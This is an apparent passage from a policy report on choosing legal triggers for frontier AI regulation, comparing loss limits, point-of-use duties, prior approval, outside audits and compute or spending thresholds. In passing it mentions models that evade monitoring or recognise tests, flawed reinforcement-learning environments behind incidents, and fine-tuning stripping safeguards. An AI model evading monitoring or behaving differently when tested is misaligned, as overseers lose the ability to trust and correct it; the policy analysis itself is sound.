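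Kaplan's second objection, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that developers could cheat by changing their training methods so that the loss got worse but the model didn't. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model never produces the letter Z, so it assigns zero probability to every token that contains one. Since −log 0 is infinite, its loss is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that, but would find it harder to judge a company that began training its models to predict several tokens at once, which might be evasion or ordinary research.

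He also fears that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. This is a serious objection to a limit on loss alone. Anthropic says it has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. If these methods improved sixfold during a one-year pause, a company could return to pre-training with the equivalent of six times as much compute. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pre-training methods. They support Pachocki's proposal even without that limit, if a reasonable third party enforces it, but Pachocki doesn't say who that would be.

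Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These additions measure much of what loss does not, but the first two have the same problems as capability testing, including models that recognise a test.

### Duties at the point of use

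A law could instead attach duties to running a model. In Ansari's example, an ability needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make many attempts or reason for longer. Such a law could account for this extra inference compute, because the provider running the model sees every request.

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring how people use models, verifying what a provider is running, and enforcing limits. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, but it may not be reliable enough for a regulator. The ratings depend heavily on one person's judgement, although a second rater who checked seven of them agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

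The favourable ratings assume a cooperative provider and a user of low or medium ability. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable government that runs the model itself, since it could switch off the monitoring or lie about which model it was using. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's built-in safeguards. A cloud company could still close the customer's account, but nobody can cut off a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

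Other proposals put duties on the businesses that use AI. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other important services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its wording was so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They also doubt that businesses could do much about a model that had learned to deceive them. A bank can check whether its lending software rejects too many applicants from one group, but it can't inspect how another company trained the model.

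### Prior approval and outside audits

Two proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Neither was law on December 4, 2026.

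Approval before release would come too late for harm that starts during a company's own testing, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Evaluators who worked at the company might have noticed the danger sooner. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall about 15-fold in that time.

Requiring approval for a harmless model also burdens its developer more than any other duty would, because the developer has to wait. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, a statute with a published standard could make the process more predictable for developers and safer for the public.

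Outside audits are closer to happening. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. These commitments carry out a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. The companies will also choose their own auditors, which creates the conflict of interest that Tuch described among gatekeepers. A regulator could assign the auditors instead and charge the companies for them.

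### One model, two companies

Suppose a large company and a small one each train the same model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and neither has trained a bigger one. The large company has $5 billion in revenue and spends $3 billion a year on AI research and development. The small company, the start-up described earlier, has $20 million in revenue and spends $90 million a year.

| Trigger | Who supplies the measurement | Large company | Small company |
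|---|---|---|---|
| California's 10^26 threshold | Developer | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU's 10^25 threshold | Developer | Covered | Covered |
| 10^25 plus $500 million in revenue | Developer | Covered | Exempt from most duties |
| $1 billion a year on research and development | Company accounts | Covered | Not covered |
| Michigan's two spending tests | Company accounts | Covered | Not covered |
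| Dangerous result in a test | Developer or outside tester | Covered if a test finds the danger | The same, if anyone runs the test |
| Common limit on loss | Developer, with no referee yet | Covered if it joins | Covered if it joins |
| Duties at the point of use | Whoever runs the model | Covered on its own servers | Covered on its own servers |
| MONITOR Act approval | Federal regulator | Depends on what counts as "advanced" | Depends on what counts as "advanced" |
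| White House accord | Auditor hired by the company | Covered if it signed | Not covered |

The two models are equally capable, so a thief or a terrorist would find either just as useful. The large company may still deserve more scrutiny, because it probably has more users and can run more copies at once. But that hardly justifies exempting the small company altogether. If testing and reporting cost $500,000, they would add less than 1 per cent to the $70 million it spent on training.

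In two years, a similar model might cost $2 million to train, and the same tests would add 25% to that cost. The case for exempting small developers will therefore get stronger as more of them become able to build such a model. Legislators could avoid part of this dilemma by having a public agency test small developers' models for free.

### Combining triggers

A law can apply when a developer meets any one of several tests, or only when it meets all of them. Suppose there are ten dangerous models, and a spending test would catch seven of them and a capability test eight. If the two tests' misses are unrelated, a law that accepts either result catches nine or ten models, while a law that requires both catches five or six. In practice, accepting either result would catch somewhat fewer, because a small company that the spending test misses is also less likely to evaluate its model thoroughly.

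A rule triggered by either result also covers more harmless models. That is acceptable if developers only have to file a report, but harder to justify if they have to wait for permission. A legislature could therefore use broad triggers for light duties and reserve narrow ones for burdensome duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid in which training one model with 10^26 FLOP, or $100 million worth of compute, would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. This would help if the developer's main risk was poor security or careless internal use. But it would not cover either company in the example, whose models cost $70 million each.

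A better combination would cover every developer with high spending, whatever compute its models used. A smaller developer would have to declare its training compute and run a standard set of tests on any model above 10^25 FLOP. It would have further duties only if the tests found a dangerous ability. The start-up would face only a modest obligation at first, and compute would serve as the initial filter that Heim and Koessler wanted. A smaller developer's dangerous model below 10^25 FLOP would still be missed unless someone else discovered the danger, so a regulator would also need the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission can.

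### Who changes the trigger, and how quickly?

At sixfold progress a year, a compute threshold will be about 1.6 times too high if officials take three months to change it, 6 times too high if they take a year, and 36 times too high if they take two. A spending limit should last longer, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models.

When the European Commission amends its threshold, the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. In California, if the legislature acted on the first official review in 2027, the new threshold would normally apply from January 2028.

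The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation consult companies and maintain a definition of covered models based on abilities relevant to the risks. The think tank cites the EU's definition of "high-impact capabilities", which refers to the most advanced models and so needs no regular amendment. But a dangerous model can drop out of a definition like this merely because better ones appear.

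Another option is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law, as FINRA's do for American brokers. An article in Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. The organisation's rules would bind all frontier developers, who could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body could recruit people who understand current training methods and replace an outdated test without waiting for Congress. But its members would benefit from tests that their own models pass, or from rules that burden new competitors, so the supervising agency would need the power to overrule it.

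Whoever decides, a statute could reduce the harm from delay by specifying what happens if they miss a deadline. For example, it could automatically halve the compute threshold in any year when officials don't complete a review. Companies just below the threshold would then have less to gain from delaying the review.
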